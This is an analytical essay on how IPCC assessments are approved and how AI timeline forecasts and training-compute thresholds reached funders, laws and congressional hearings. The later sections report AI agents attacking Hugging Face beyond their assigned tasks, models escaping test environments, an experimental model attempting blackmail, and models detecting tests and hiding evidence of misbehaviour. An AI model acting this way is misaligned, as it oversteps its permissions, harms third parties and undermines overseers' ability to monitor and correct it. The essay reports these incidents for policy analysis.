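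The correction reached ministers before it reached many climate scientists. The IPCC had produced assessed projections only for global average temperature and sea level. Anyone studying local rainfall, harvests or heatwaves still had to download the raw CMIP6 results, and many just averaged them. In *Climate simulations*, published in *Nature*, Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022) warned that the rest of the field needed to follow the IPCC in weighting models by how well they match other evidence. Their companion article for Carbon Brief suggested that researchers could drop the models whose shorter-term response to carbon dioxide lies outside the IPCC's likely range, which removes about 40% of them and closely reproduces the assessed warming. Alternatively, researchers could keep every model and study the effects of a given level of warming, such as 2°C, regardless of the year in which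 each model reaches it.

Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) objected to the first remedy in a letter titled *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*. Hausfather's group had itself recommended keeping the hot models for studying unlikely but very damaging outcomes, because a sensitivity above 5°C remains possible. The average was wrong for describing the most likely future, but a government planning for a bad future would still want to see the models that project one.

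### Putting the result into calibrated language

IPCC authors attach two kinds of label to a finding. The first expresses probability:

- virtually certain: 99–100%
- very likely: 90–100%
- likely: 66–100%
- about as likely as not: 33–66%
- unlikely: 0–33%
- very unlikely: 0–10%
- exceptionally unlikely: 0–1%

The second label gives the authors' confidence in the finding, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. Confidence depends mainly on how strong the evidence is and how closely published studies agree.

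For climate sensitivity, Allan and colleagues gave a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C with high confidence, while the previous report gave 1.5°C to 4.5°C and no best estimate. Their very likely range was 2°C to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower end but only medium confidence in the upper. This difference matches the arithmetic of λ, which makes high sensitivities harder to exclude than low ones. A minister can learn from this that there may be as much as one chance in three of a value outside 2.5–4°C, and that the upper end, which is more dangerous, is also less certain.

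Kokotajlo gave the Senate a probability of 50% but no grade for the evidence behind it, though he did call the estimate a guess. An IPCC author would have had to agree on a grade with the chapter's other authors and then defend it to reviewers.

### Approval, line by line

Delegates review the summary one paragraph at a time in a plenary session. After they comment, the authors withdraw to work out a response. Smaller groups settle any remaining disputes before the text returns to the plenary.

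Governments approved the paragraph on climate sensitivity fairly easily in 2021. Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine said the term "equilibrium climate sensitivity" was too complicated for policymakers. Japan did not understand what an "emergent constraint" was, and wanted to add a measure of shorter-term warming. The authors added a definition of sensitivity and put the lines of evidence in a footnote, but did not add Japan's measure. South Africa and others asked them to say how much the range had narrowed. The estimate of 3°C did not change.

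Delegates paid closer attention to how the text described the models. The United Kingdom said it was difficult to talk about an average for CMIP6, and the authors then removed a reference to the models' mean sensitivity. Saudi Arabia wanted to replace "will" with "is projected to" wherever the text described future temperatures. The authors refused because their way of dealing with the hot models meant the estimates no longer came from projections alone, so "projected" would have been inaccurate.

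The full report, which is far too long to approve line by line, then goes to governments for acceptance. Its cover must describe it as accepted "but not approved in detail". If the approved summary differs from the chapters, the authors adjust the chapters and list the changes. The list in the IPCC's *Climate Change 2021* (2021) includes a change to a passage comparing the new estimate of when warming would reach 1.5°C with an earlier one. The authors replaced "about 10 years earlier than the midpoint" with "in the early part".

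Scientists edit the scientific report to match the text that diplomats have negotiated, but the rules allow only the edits that consistency requires. The IPCC publishes a list of these edits, so anyone can check whether one went further.

### What approval does to a summary

Most accounts of approval sessions are anecdotal, but *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) measures how the text changes. It compares the draft sent to governments with the final version for all eight summaries in the fourth and fifth assessments, published between 2007 and 2014. Every final version was longer, by 17% to 53%. In the fifth assessment, the average length rose from 8,309 words to 10,518.

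For one of the eight, the 2014 summary on the impacts of climate change, they also had the version that the authors took into the approval session, so they could separate the changes authors made before the session, after reading governments' written comments, from those made during it. They counted 886 changes, of which 598, about two-thirds, came before the session. They assigned each change up to two purposes from a list of 11. The table shows the main purposes as a share of all those assigned at each stage.

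| Purpose of the change | Before the session | During the session |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
| More complete examples | 8% | 15% |
| Emphasis | 9% | 12% |
| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% |
| How far to qualify a statement | 5% | 6% |
| Balance | 3% | 5% |

About 6% of the changes made in the session concerned how far to qualify a statement, hardly more than the share among the changes the authors made on their own. That share should be larger if governments mainly used the session to water the text down. But the categories do not show whether a change made a claim stronger or weaker, and a softer sentence could easily count as a change of emphasis or even of clarity. One of the four researchers, Chris Field, had also co-chaired the working group that wrote this summary, so the team had unusual knowledge of why people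 made each change, but also a reason to think well of the result.

Most of the text became longer and often clearer, but the averages hide a few large cuts to passages that would have been among the most awkward in climate negotiations. In the 2014 summary on reducing emissions, a section on international cooperation shrank by 66%, from 677 words to 233, and three figures that grouped countries' emissions by region or income were removed. In the synthesis report of the same assessment, delegates removed a whole box about the central aim of the UN climate treaty.

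### Softened wording

The complaint that governments weaken the science has some merit. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* gives an example from the 2023 synthesis report. Finland wanted the summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected, and the line was left out.

Defenders of the procedure point to the role scientists play in it. Jean-Pascal van Ypersele, a former vice-chair of the IPCC, said in *Experts approve key UN climate science report* (2021) that the authors had the last word on every sentence. Governments also push for both stronger and weaker wording. The 2021 draft stated that "human influence has warmed the climate system". Luxembourg and other countries wanted to call this unequivocal, and China, India and Saudi Arabia resisted. The final text used the stronger wording but gave a narrower list of what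 had warmed.

Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, agrees that the authors judge whether a revision fits the underlying report, but found that sentences can still become vaguer or disappear. The authors can refuse to print a false statement, but they have much less power to keep a true one that a single government will not accept, because leaving it out doesn't contradict the chapters. The omitted material remains in the full report.

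Preparing for objections helps authors get contested findings through government approval. In 2013 the authors wanted the summary to include the carbon budget, which links the total carbon dioxide that people emit to the warming that follows. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed it, and it was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved, according to *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea travelled through the IPCC. The authors had heard rumours of opposition and had written the chapter with the likely objections in mind. Mach and colleagues found that the passage on cumulative emissions grew by 90% during approval.

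The governments that agree on the text are also only those still present at the end of the session. The 2023 session ran two days over. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) reports that by the Saturday night many delegates who could not change their flights had left, a large number of them from developing countries. The scientists are unevenly spread across countries too. Hughes found that 34% of the authors who drafted the summaries of the last two assessments came from the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

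### Extremes, assumptions and errors

A group that has to agree may also settle on the claims it can defend most easily and leave out the worst cases. Sea level is the usual example. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s. This range excluded any future speeding-up in the flow of the ice sheets, because the authors did not think the models could represent it. The summary said so and added that larger values were possible, but a coastal planner who looked in its table for a number would have found a maximum of 59 cm.

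In the IPCC's 2021 summary, Allan and colleagues gave a likely sea level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. They added, with low confidence, that they could not rule out a rise approaching two metres. Saudi Arabia questioned another low-confidence statement in the summary, about tropical cyclones. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired the working group, answered that the IPCC had included such statements before when they might matter for policy. Calibrated language lets authors report a dangerous outcome without pretending to know how probable it is.

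The checks are weaker for models whose results depend mostly on assumptions about people. The IPCC's working group on reducing emissions relies on integrated assessment models, which combine a simplified climate model with a model of the economy to calculate how emissions might fall. *Blurred boundaries at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* argues that proper documentation of the assumptions behind these scenarios is "effectively non-existent". Jim Skea, now the IPCC's chair, and his colleagues had pointed to several improvements, including a public database of scenarios and a wider range of people involved. The dispute matters for proposals to copy the IPCC for AI because AI takeoff models are more like these economic models than like models of atmospheric physics. Both depend on guesses about investment and the returns to research.

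Plain mistakes also get through. A chapter of the 2007 report on impacts stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. The date came from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had it from a magazine article. Glaciers that size cannot melt so quickly. The claim was in a long regional chapter rather than the summary, so governments never went over it line by line.

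After the error became public, the IPCC told critics that its assessments were as close to error-free as possible but could never be entirely so, according to IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations. In 2010 the IPCC and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council found that reviewers had questioned the glacier passage and that the authors had not dealt with their comments properly. Among other changes, it recommended giving review editors more authority.

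The IPCC (2011) revised its rules at a session in Kampala the following year. Authors must now fully justify any unpublished source, and a written protocol sets out how to investigate and correct a suspected error in a finished report. Neither rule would necessarily have stopped the glacier claim, because reviewers had caught it under the old rules and the next step failed. The mistake is still some evidence in favor of the procedure, since a reader could trace the claim to its source and look up who had objected.

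Politicians may also not take in the finished text. The IPCC's 2022 report on reducing emissions found that, in scenarios that keep warming to about 1.5°C, global emissions peak before 2025 at the latest. Governments had approved that sentence, but the survey study *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* found that UK legislators had not absorbed it.

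### Going around the IPCC

Governments do not have to use the IPCC's assessment. In 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, chose five researchers known for doubting mainstream conclusions about climate change and asked them to write a separate report. The Department of Energy published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate* that July, after a few months' work, and invited public comments only afterwards. Its chapter on climate sensitivity gives weight to studies with lower estimates than the IPCC's.

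The US Environmental Protection Agency cited the report on the day of its release, in a proposal to withdraw the 2009 "endangerment finding", the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles. More than 85 climate scientists published a rebuttal of over 400 pages within about five weeks. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees when it set up the group. The agency repealed the finding the next month, but it based the repeal on legal grounds rather than on the report's scientific claims.

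Five authors chosen by a minister got their text into a proposed rule within months, whereas the IPCC's 2021 report took more than four years. The IPCC could not keep the text out of the proposal, but it made the rebuttal easier, because critics could compare each claim with an existing assessment that the US government itself had approved in 2021. Someone who wants to contest an AI forecast before a committee has to assemble the other evidence from scratch.

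The United States has since stopped taking part in the IPCC. It missed the session in Hangzhou in February 2025, its first absence since 1988, and the session in Lima that October. In January 2026 President Trump ordered a withdrawal from the IPCC and 65 other international bodies. The IPCC replied that participation is voluntary and open to every member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization, with or without a formal announcement. A later president could therefore send a delegation again. The country also missed the meeting in Bangkok in late March 2026, where a budget shortfall was one of the main difficulties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back* (2026).

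Money is the more immediate problem. According to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate* (2026), the United States has provided around 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, about $67 million, but paid nothing in 2025. The scientific work has suffered less. The US government nominated no authors for the seventh assessment, but others nominated American scientists, and 55 authors at US institutions are working on its three main reports. Charities and a group of universities are helping to pay for their travel. If nothing changes, these scientists will help write the reports, but the US government will have no say in the wording of the summaries.

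## From compute forecasts to grants and legal thresholds

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, paid for the AI timeline models and was their first audience. Its staff wrote the biological anchors and takeoff reports to help it decide how to spend its money. It also funded much of the research on governing AI through computing power, and several laws now use training compute thresholds to define which AI models they cover. The forecasts may have led to these laws, but the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

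### What Open Philanthropy wanted to know

In 2016 Karnofsky argued that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, and Open Philanthropy started making grants on that assumption. Cotra's 2020 report supported the assumption, which she described to Filan as "what we were interim betting on before doing the report".

A firmer case still helped Open Philanthropy justify spending more on AI relative to other global risks and persuade people to work on the problem. It also allowed more specific grants, because a funder that expects AI within 20 years can guess which companies will build it and roughly how. Finding no plausible route to transformative AI within 30 years would have changed more. Cotra thought Open Philanthropy would then have talked much less about AI and put more into slow projects, such as working with high-school students.

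Open Philanthropy maintains that it has no institutional view on AI and that its staff often disagree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the research institute MIRI, doubts that this describes how Open Philanthropy made grants. In a forum post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he recalled its staff telling him that Cotra's views were representative and would affect MIRI's chances of funding. He thought her forecast dates were much too late and had steered money away from people with more urgent views.

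A researcher who had worked at a lab with Open Philanthropy funding replied that a median of about 30 years fairly summarized the funder's view in 2020, but that it had made little difference to grants for technical research. Funders tend to plan for early dates whatever their median, because they can influence those futures more easily. The researcher also remembered asking Open Philanthropy for its view on a question and getting no answer, because it did not want grantees to fit their views to its own. Both accounts are recollections by people who had taken sides in the argument.

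### Grants for research on compute

The dates of the grants are better evidence. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which has published widely on AI chips and export controls. Cotra posted her draft 20 months later, so it cannot have prompted the grant. Open Philanthropy has also funded Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), whose researchers did much of the early work on compute governance, the study of how governments could oversee AI through the chips and computing operations that training requires. Inspectors can monitor chips much more easily than ideas, because a large training run needs thousands of specialized chips that come from a handful of suppliers.

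Cotra's report fits this research well because it treats compute as the main obstacle to transformative AI. But a funder worried since 2016 could have made the same grants without it. Epoch AI wrote in 2022 that, "anecdotally", people had already used her results in AI governance work, but it gave no examples. This is evidence that the report circulated among these researchers, but it doesn't show much beyond that.

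### How to estimate training compute

During training, a language model predicts one token (a word or part of a word) after another, and after its predictions it works backwards to find how each parameter should change. The prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward step takes about four. This gives a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

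For a model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is nine times the threshold in the EU's AI Act but 10% below the one in California and New York. Training on another 1.7 trillion tokens would put the model above that threshold too.

The rule works less well for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many large models now do. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the estimate would fall to 9 × 10²⁴ operations, below all of these thresholds, though a press release could still call it a trillion-parameter model. Developers also train models further after the first run, and those operations have to be counted separately.

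A developer can check the estimate against its hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip running at about 40% of its theoretical maximum performs around 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 25,000 of them would need about 104 days for the training run above. Outsiders usually have to guess both the token count and the number of chip-days.

### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Adopted | Status in December 2026 |
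|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | 10²⁶ | October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force since August 2024 | Duties for these models apply since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | December 2025 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

President Biden's order required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above the threshold and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. A US export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, also used 10²⁶ (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*), but the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

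Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents, although it may contest the presumption. California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish and follow a safety framework. According to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), technology industry lobbying weakened the bill before it passed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law.

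### Where the numbers came from

The 2023 order does not show how 10²⁶ was derived. The figure was to apply only until the Commerce Department defined better technical conditions. It is about five times GPT-4's estimated training compute, so it covered no publicly known model at the time but would probably cover a successor.

The EU's legislators explained their threshold in a little more detail. In recital 111 of the AI Act, they described training compute as one approximation of what a model can do, and called for an initial threshold that the Commission would adjust as algorithms and hardware improved. In a question-and-answer document from December 2023, the Commission said that the 10²⁵ threshold captured the most advanced models at the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Neither text mentions a date for AGI or an estimate of the compute it would require.

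Thresholds taken directly from the forecasts would also have been much higher. The lowest of Cotra's anchors has a median of 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 100 times the American threshold and 1,000 times the European one. Davidson's default for AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks is 10³² FLOP. A law using either figure would probably not cover any model even now. Caution could justify a threshold well below the lowest anchor, but it would justify 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ just as well as the figures chosen.

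California seems to have taken its 10²⁶ threshold from the executive order. State Senator Scott Wiener used the same number in SB 1047 in February 2024, less than four months after the order. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting among other things that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener then wrote SB 53. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 press release, Wiener credited the group's recommendations for the new provisions. The threshold cannot have come from the group, because it was in SB 1047 before the group existed.

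The first version of SB 1047 also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This amounted to a threshold in effective compute, which is closer to how forecasters think about compute. Legislators removed the clause. It would have accounted for improvements in algorithms, but developers would have had to predict how their models would perform to know whether the law applied to them.

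The connection through the funder is better documented. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting Biden's order, including its reporting requirements for the most powerful models, and that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. This is evidence that an Open Philanthropy grantee influenced the rule. It doesn't show that anyone at RAND or in the White House took 10²⁶ from a timeline model, or that the rule would have been different without Cotra's model.

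The forecasts and the laws share the premise that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Cotra needed it to get from a compute budget to a date, and legislators needed it to define a legal category by operation count. Both could have taken it from the AI companies. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan showed that language models improve predictably with more parameters, data and compute. Their paper also popularized the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

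On the available evidence, none of the four thresholds depends on a timeline forecast. The EU's comes from a comparison with existing models, and the American ones come from an unexplained figure that later drafters kept. Climate policy also has round numbers that politicians chose. Governments wrote the 1.5°C limit into the Paris Agreement in 2015 and invited the IPCC to report on it. The IPCC's 2018 report compared the effects of 1.5°C and 2°C of warming. Governments that adopted 10²⁶ could find individual papers on compute thresholds, but no similar assessment comparing the risks above and below that threshold.

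### Frontier models below the threshold

Kaplan later co-founded Anthropic and is now its chief science officer. On 4 December 2026, he disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He also said that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed more than compute to recent growth in capabilities.

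The count includes the later stages of training, according to a clarification quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there who estimates the size of AI models, had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for some of Anthropic's Opus models. If those are among the models Kaplan meant, the guess was at least three times too high. Nesov also pointed out that "most" does not mean all, so the largest models, such as Claude Fable, could be above the line.

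Under SB 53, a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations is not a "frontier model", however capable it is. The law would not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report when releasing such a model, though Anthropic would still have duties for any model above the threshold. The EU's lower threshold should cover more of these models, but it may not cover all of them, since Kaplan wrote that many had used considerably less than 10²⁶.

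Algorithms also seem to be improving much faster than Cotra assumed. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many tests on a single scale to compare models from different years, and estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient every year. Over three years, the faster of Cotra's rates cuts the compute needed for a given result to about a third, while a sixfold annual gain cuts it to 1/216. At that pace, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using fewer than 10²⁵ after about 15 months, and roughly 5 × 10²³ after three years.

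Hardware is also getting cheaper. The think tank CNAS estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about 1,000-fold in five years. Models below a fixed threshold therefore become more capable and affordable to more people over time.

This is a serious problem for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large groups of chips. The LessWrong discussion began with one of them, Plan A, which would make advances in algorithms public on the assumption that only monitored sites had enough compute to exploit them. Kaplan's disclosure makes a secret project look easier. Nesov replied that the danger depends on how much compute the most worrying abilities need. If Claude Fable took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a rival would still need 10²⁶ to match it. This reasoning supports the threshold for today's strongest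 models, but another threefold gain in efficiency would put an equally capable model well below it.

### Thresholds as a first screen

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of GovAI defended compute thresholds on narrower grounds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They wanted regulators to use them as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, then rely on other evidence to decide what a developer must do. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, when there is no model whose abilities can be tested. The count also costs little to produce, and most small companies can see at once that they are exempt. Heim and Koessler also wanted regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

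The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a new law, and can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. In California, SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

It is less clear whether regulators should raise or lower the compute threshold. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI similarly concluded that regulators would have to either cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise their thresholds over time. Raising the threshold keeps the workload manageable but lets more dangerous models through. A regulator who wants the threshold to match a constant level of ability has to lower it as algorithms improve, by a factor of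 six a year according to Ho and colleagues' estimate. The choice depends on whether the law is meant to cover the few leading developers or everyone who can build a model of a certain strength, because a compute threshold cannot do both for long.

A threshold is also only one condition for oversight. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not think the Hugging Face break-in met SB 53's threshold for reporting incidents. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by researchers from the Carnegie Endowment, GovAI and elsewhere, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, which makes gaps in what companies must report especially damaging.

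In November 2026 Newsom's administration recommended baseline safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development, and a power to limit AI that designs its own successors. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cites as its main reason dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments, and also raises concern about companies using AI to build AI. Standards for every developer would make California less dependent on the compute threshold.

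## Forecasts and scenario essays in legislatures

No compute threshold in law seems to rest on a timeline forecast. Forecasts have reached Congress more directly through a former OpenAI researcher's long essay predicting a government AGI project, and through witnesses who have told committees when they expect powerful AI to arrive.

### *Situational Awareness* and the call for a Manhattan Project

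Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on how to control AI smarter than people until the company fired him in April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, an essay series of about 165 pages in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

In the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, he wrote, OpenAI's models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student, while effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 powers of ten. He expected another 3 to 6 powers of ten in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of about five, or a factor of 100,000. He also expected developers to remove limits that made chatbots less useful, for example by letting them operate a computer and work on one problem for weeks. A second jump as large as the first, he argued, would produce AI that could do the work of an AI researcher.

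From there he argued much as Davidson had. Companies could run a huge number of these AI researchers at once and might fit ten years of progress in algorithms into a year or less, so superintelligence could follow before 2030. Aschenbrenner also drew political conclusions. He thought the companies' security was far too weak to keep their models from Chinese spies, and that no start-up could handle superintelligence. He predicted that the US government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

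The argument's weakest step is from compute to ability. A high-school student is a poor unit of measurement, since GPT-4 knew far more than any student and still failed at some simple puzzles. Effective compute could grow by another factor of 100,000, as Aschenbrenner expected, without producing a model as capable as a researcher. "Strikingly plausible" is also hard to use because one reader could take it to mean 20% and another 70%.

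Party leaders in Congress appoint the members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The first key recommendation in its November 2024 annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. Specifically, the commission proposed that Congress give the executive branch authority and money for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and that the Defense Secretary give AI supplies the rating that puts the most urgent military orders ahead of all others.

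The recommendation defines AGI but gives no date, probability or source. The definition combines two different levels, since systems must be at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, and that countries that were first to exploit rapid technological change had often shifted the balance of power.

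The journalist Garrison Lovely looked in the report for evidence that China was in such a race and found none. The omission was serious because the case for a crash programme depends heavily on having a rival to beat. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang raised a different objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), arguing that China would not stand by while the United States built a decisive weapon, and that an American Manhattan Project could provoke sabotage or worse.

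The recommendation clearly resembles Aschenbrenner's essay, then five months old, but it does not name him and leaves out much of what he wanted. He expected a government project partly because he thought companies would fail to secure their models and to keep them under control, and the commission's two actions address neither problem. The comparison with the Manhattan Project was also common among people writing about AI and China. Judging by the recommendation alone, the essay doesn't reach even the lowest grade of uptake, a mention. A commissioner's account of what the members had read could change that.

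Congress later took a much smaller step when it told the Pentagon, in the defence authorization act for 2026, to set up a steering committee on AI more advanced than any existing system, including AGI. The committee's tasks include analysing where the technology is likely to go, but the act itself does not adopt a forecast.

### The House hearing of June 2025

The Manhattan Project came up again on 25 June 2025, when the House committee on competition with China held a hearing on AI. Representative Ritchie Torres called for the same urgency and predicted that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century. He asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, whether the analogy was right. Clark thought it was partly wrong, because private companies had built the most advanced AI, but agreed that the country needed to prioritize energy and computing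 power. Another member, Zach Nunn, called AI "the Manhattan Project of our generation". Neither member mentioned the commission or Aschenbrenner.

In the transcript of *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, three witnesses and one member make claims about timing. Nobody at the hearing named *AI 2027*, although it had come out less than three months earlier.

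| Speaker | Claim | Basis given |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | "Powerful AI" could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027 | His own belief |
| Clark, later | Truly transformative technology will arrive at the end of 2026 | Anthropic's expectation |
| Clark, later still | Very powerful systems will exist in "single-digit years" | Anthropic's belief |
| Mark Beall, AI Policy Network (an advocacy group) | Nobody knows when AGI will come, but it may be sooner than anyone is prepared for | The "San Francisco consensus" |
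| Beall, later | Superintelligence could come in the next several years | None |
| Thomas Mahnken, Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (a defence think tank) | How the AI competition will develop is difficult or impossible to predict | General uncertainty |
| Representative Nathaniel Moran | AI will soon be able to do its own research and development | "My understanding" |

Clark explained "powerful AI" with a phrase that Anthropic uses, "a country of geniuses in a data center". He did not give a probability, and his wording changed over the morning. He first said it could be possible to build such a system by early 2027, then that Anthropic expected one at the end of 2026. Near the end he told Representative Ro Khanna that powerful AI "arrives" at the end of 2026 or early 2027. Nobody asked whether he meant that powerful AI was possible by then or that it was likely, though a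 company could think it possible and still consider it unlikely.

No one asked what the date was based on, although members and witnesses gave sources for other numbers. Beall cited a report by two think tanks for his estimate that smugglers had taken 100,000 advanced chips into China in a year, and Torres cited Politico for the number of clean energy projects at risk. For the arrival of AGI, Beall cited only the San Francisco consensus, a name for what many people in the AI industry believe. Those people know the technology well, but some of them also use that belief to raise money, and a shared opinion within one industry is different from several independent estimates.

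Representative Ashley Hinson came closest to asking where Anthropic got its views. She said that members of its team had held influential roles at Open Philanthropy and in the Biden administration, and asked how the company managed conflicts of interest. Clark replied that Anthropic worked with people from many backgrounds and had a simple goal, to win the race and make reliable technology, and Hinson did not follow up.

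Clark's date still mattered to several arguments at the hearing. When Khanna asked how soon the government needed agreed tests for dangerous abilities, Clark said ideally within a year, because powerful AI would arrive soon after that. He also used the short timeline to argue to Representative Seth Moulton that states should stay free to regulate AI if Congress did not. Congress was then debating a moratorium on state AI laws, and Moulton said he hoped Clark's answer would inform his colleagues' votes. Six days after the hearing, the Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1. But the hearing was in the House, and many state officials and child safety groups had opposed the moratorium for reasons unrelated to AGI.

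Moran's question came closest to *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI takes over AI research, and he asked how the United States could benefit from this while keeping China from doing the same. Beall answered that an AI able to build its own successors was the "very clear red line" where the danger starts. Clark said that nobody would want the next AI to be designed by one that occasionally tries blackmail, referring to an experiment in which Anthropic's model had done so. Congress therefore heard the central idea of a takeoff model, but no actual model or estimate of how fast a takeoff would be. Moran could have got the idea from *AI 2027*, the companies or his own staff, so his words alone don't show that he was referring to the scenario.

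For Clark's date the grade is testimony. For *AI 2027* this hearing provides no evidence of uptake at all.

### Kokotajlo before the Senate

Fifteen months later, on 30 September 2026, *AI 2027*'s lead author, Kokotajlo, testified in person before the Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri. He spent one sentence of his five-minute statement on his guess that there was about a 50% chance of AI research being automated by the end of 2028, and he did not explain in the statement how he had reached that number.

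Kokotajlo spent most of the time on what had already happened. About a thousand OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, knowing that this was outside their assigned tasks. He warned that if companies automate AI research, they will have swarms hundreds of times larger, and people will be like a board of directors that relies on AI to explain what its company is doing. He also expected misbehaviour to become harder to notice, because AI models increasingly detect when they are being tested, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and their skill at hacking could help them hide the evidence. A senator could have accepted nearly all of this while thinking 2028 was much too early.

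The date matters more for his recommendations. He first asked for more transparency, pointing out that OpenAI had let the evaluator METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on site. He also wanted the government to make companies use less of their computing power for AI research. According to the estimates he cited, OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of theirs this way, and he suggested cutting that share to, for example, 10%. The rest could be used to serve customers, lower prices and do safety research.

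A cut from half to 10% leaves a company with a fifth of its former research compute. How much time that buys depends on how quickly the company is growing. If its total compute triples every year, the smaller share will be worth as much as the old one after about a year and a half:

time to recover = ln(5) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 1.5 years

If the total only doubles each year, this takes about 2.3 years. Progress would continue more slowly in the meantime, and a company might use its remaining research compute more carefully, so the cap would cause a delay of uncertain length. A delay of a year or two could make a large difference to someone who expects automated research in 2028, but a senator who expects it in 2045 has less reason to impose the cap now.

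Officials would also have to decide what counts as AI research, because a company could relabel a training run as safety work or product development. Kokotajlo proposed testing whether a slowdown was real by checking whether the trend towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI bends downwards. But some of the most useful data on that trend, such as staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their coding, come from the companies.

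According to a viewer who commented under the published statement, Hawley was interested in making AI companies legally liable for harm, and Kokotajlo agreed that liability was necessary but thought it would not be enough. That disagreement has little to do with whether automated research comes in 2028 or ten years later.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would create a federal testing programme for advanced AI. The bill describes AI as advancing "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains" but gives no date. It also calls for options, possibly including nationalization, "if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise". Officials running the programme would have to judge when that condition was met, and would presumably need forecasts to do so. The bill does not specify which forecasts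 they should use or how probable "likely" is.

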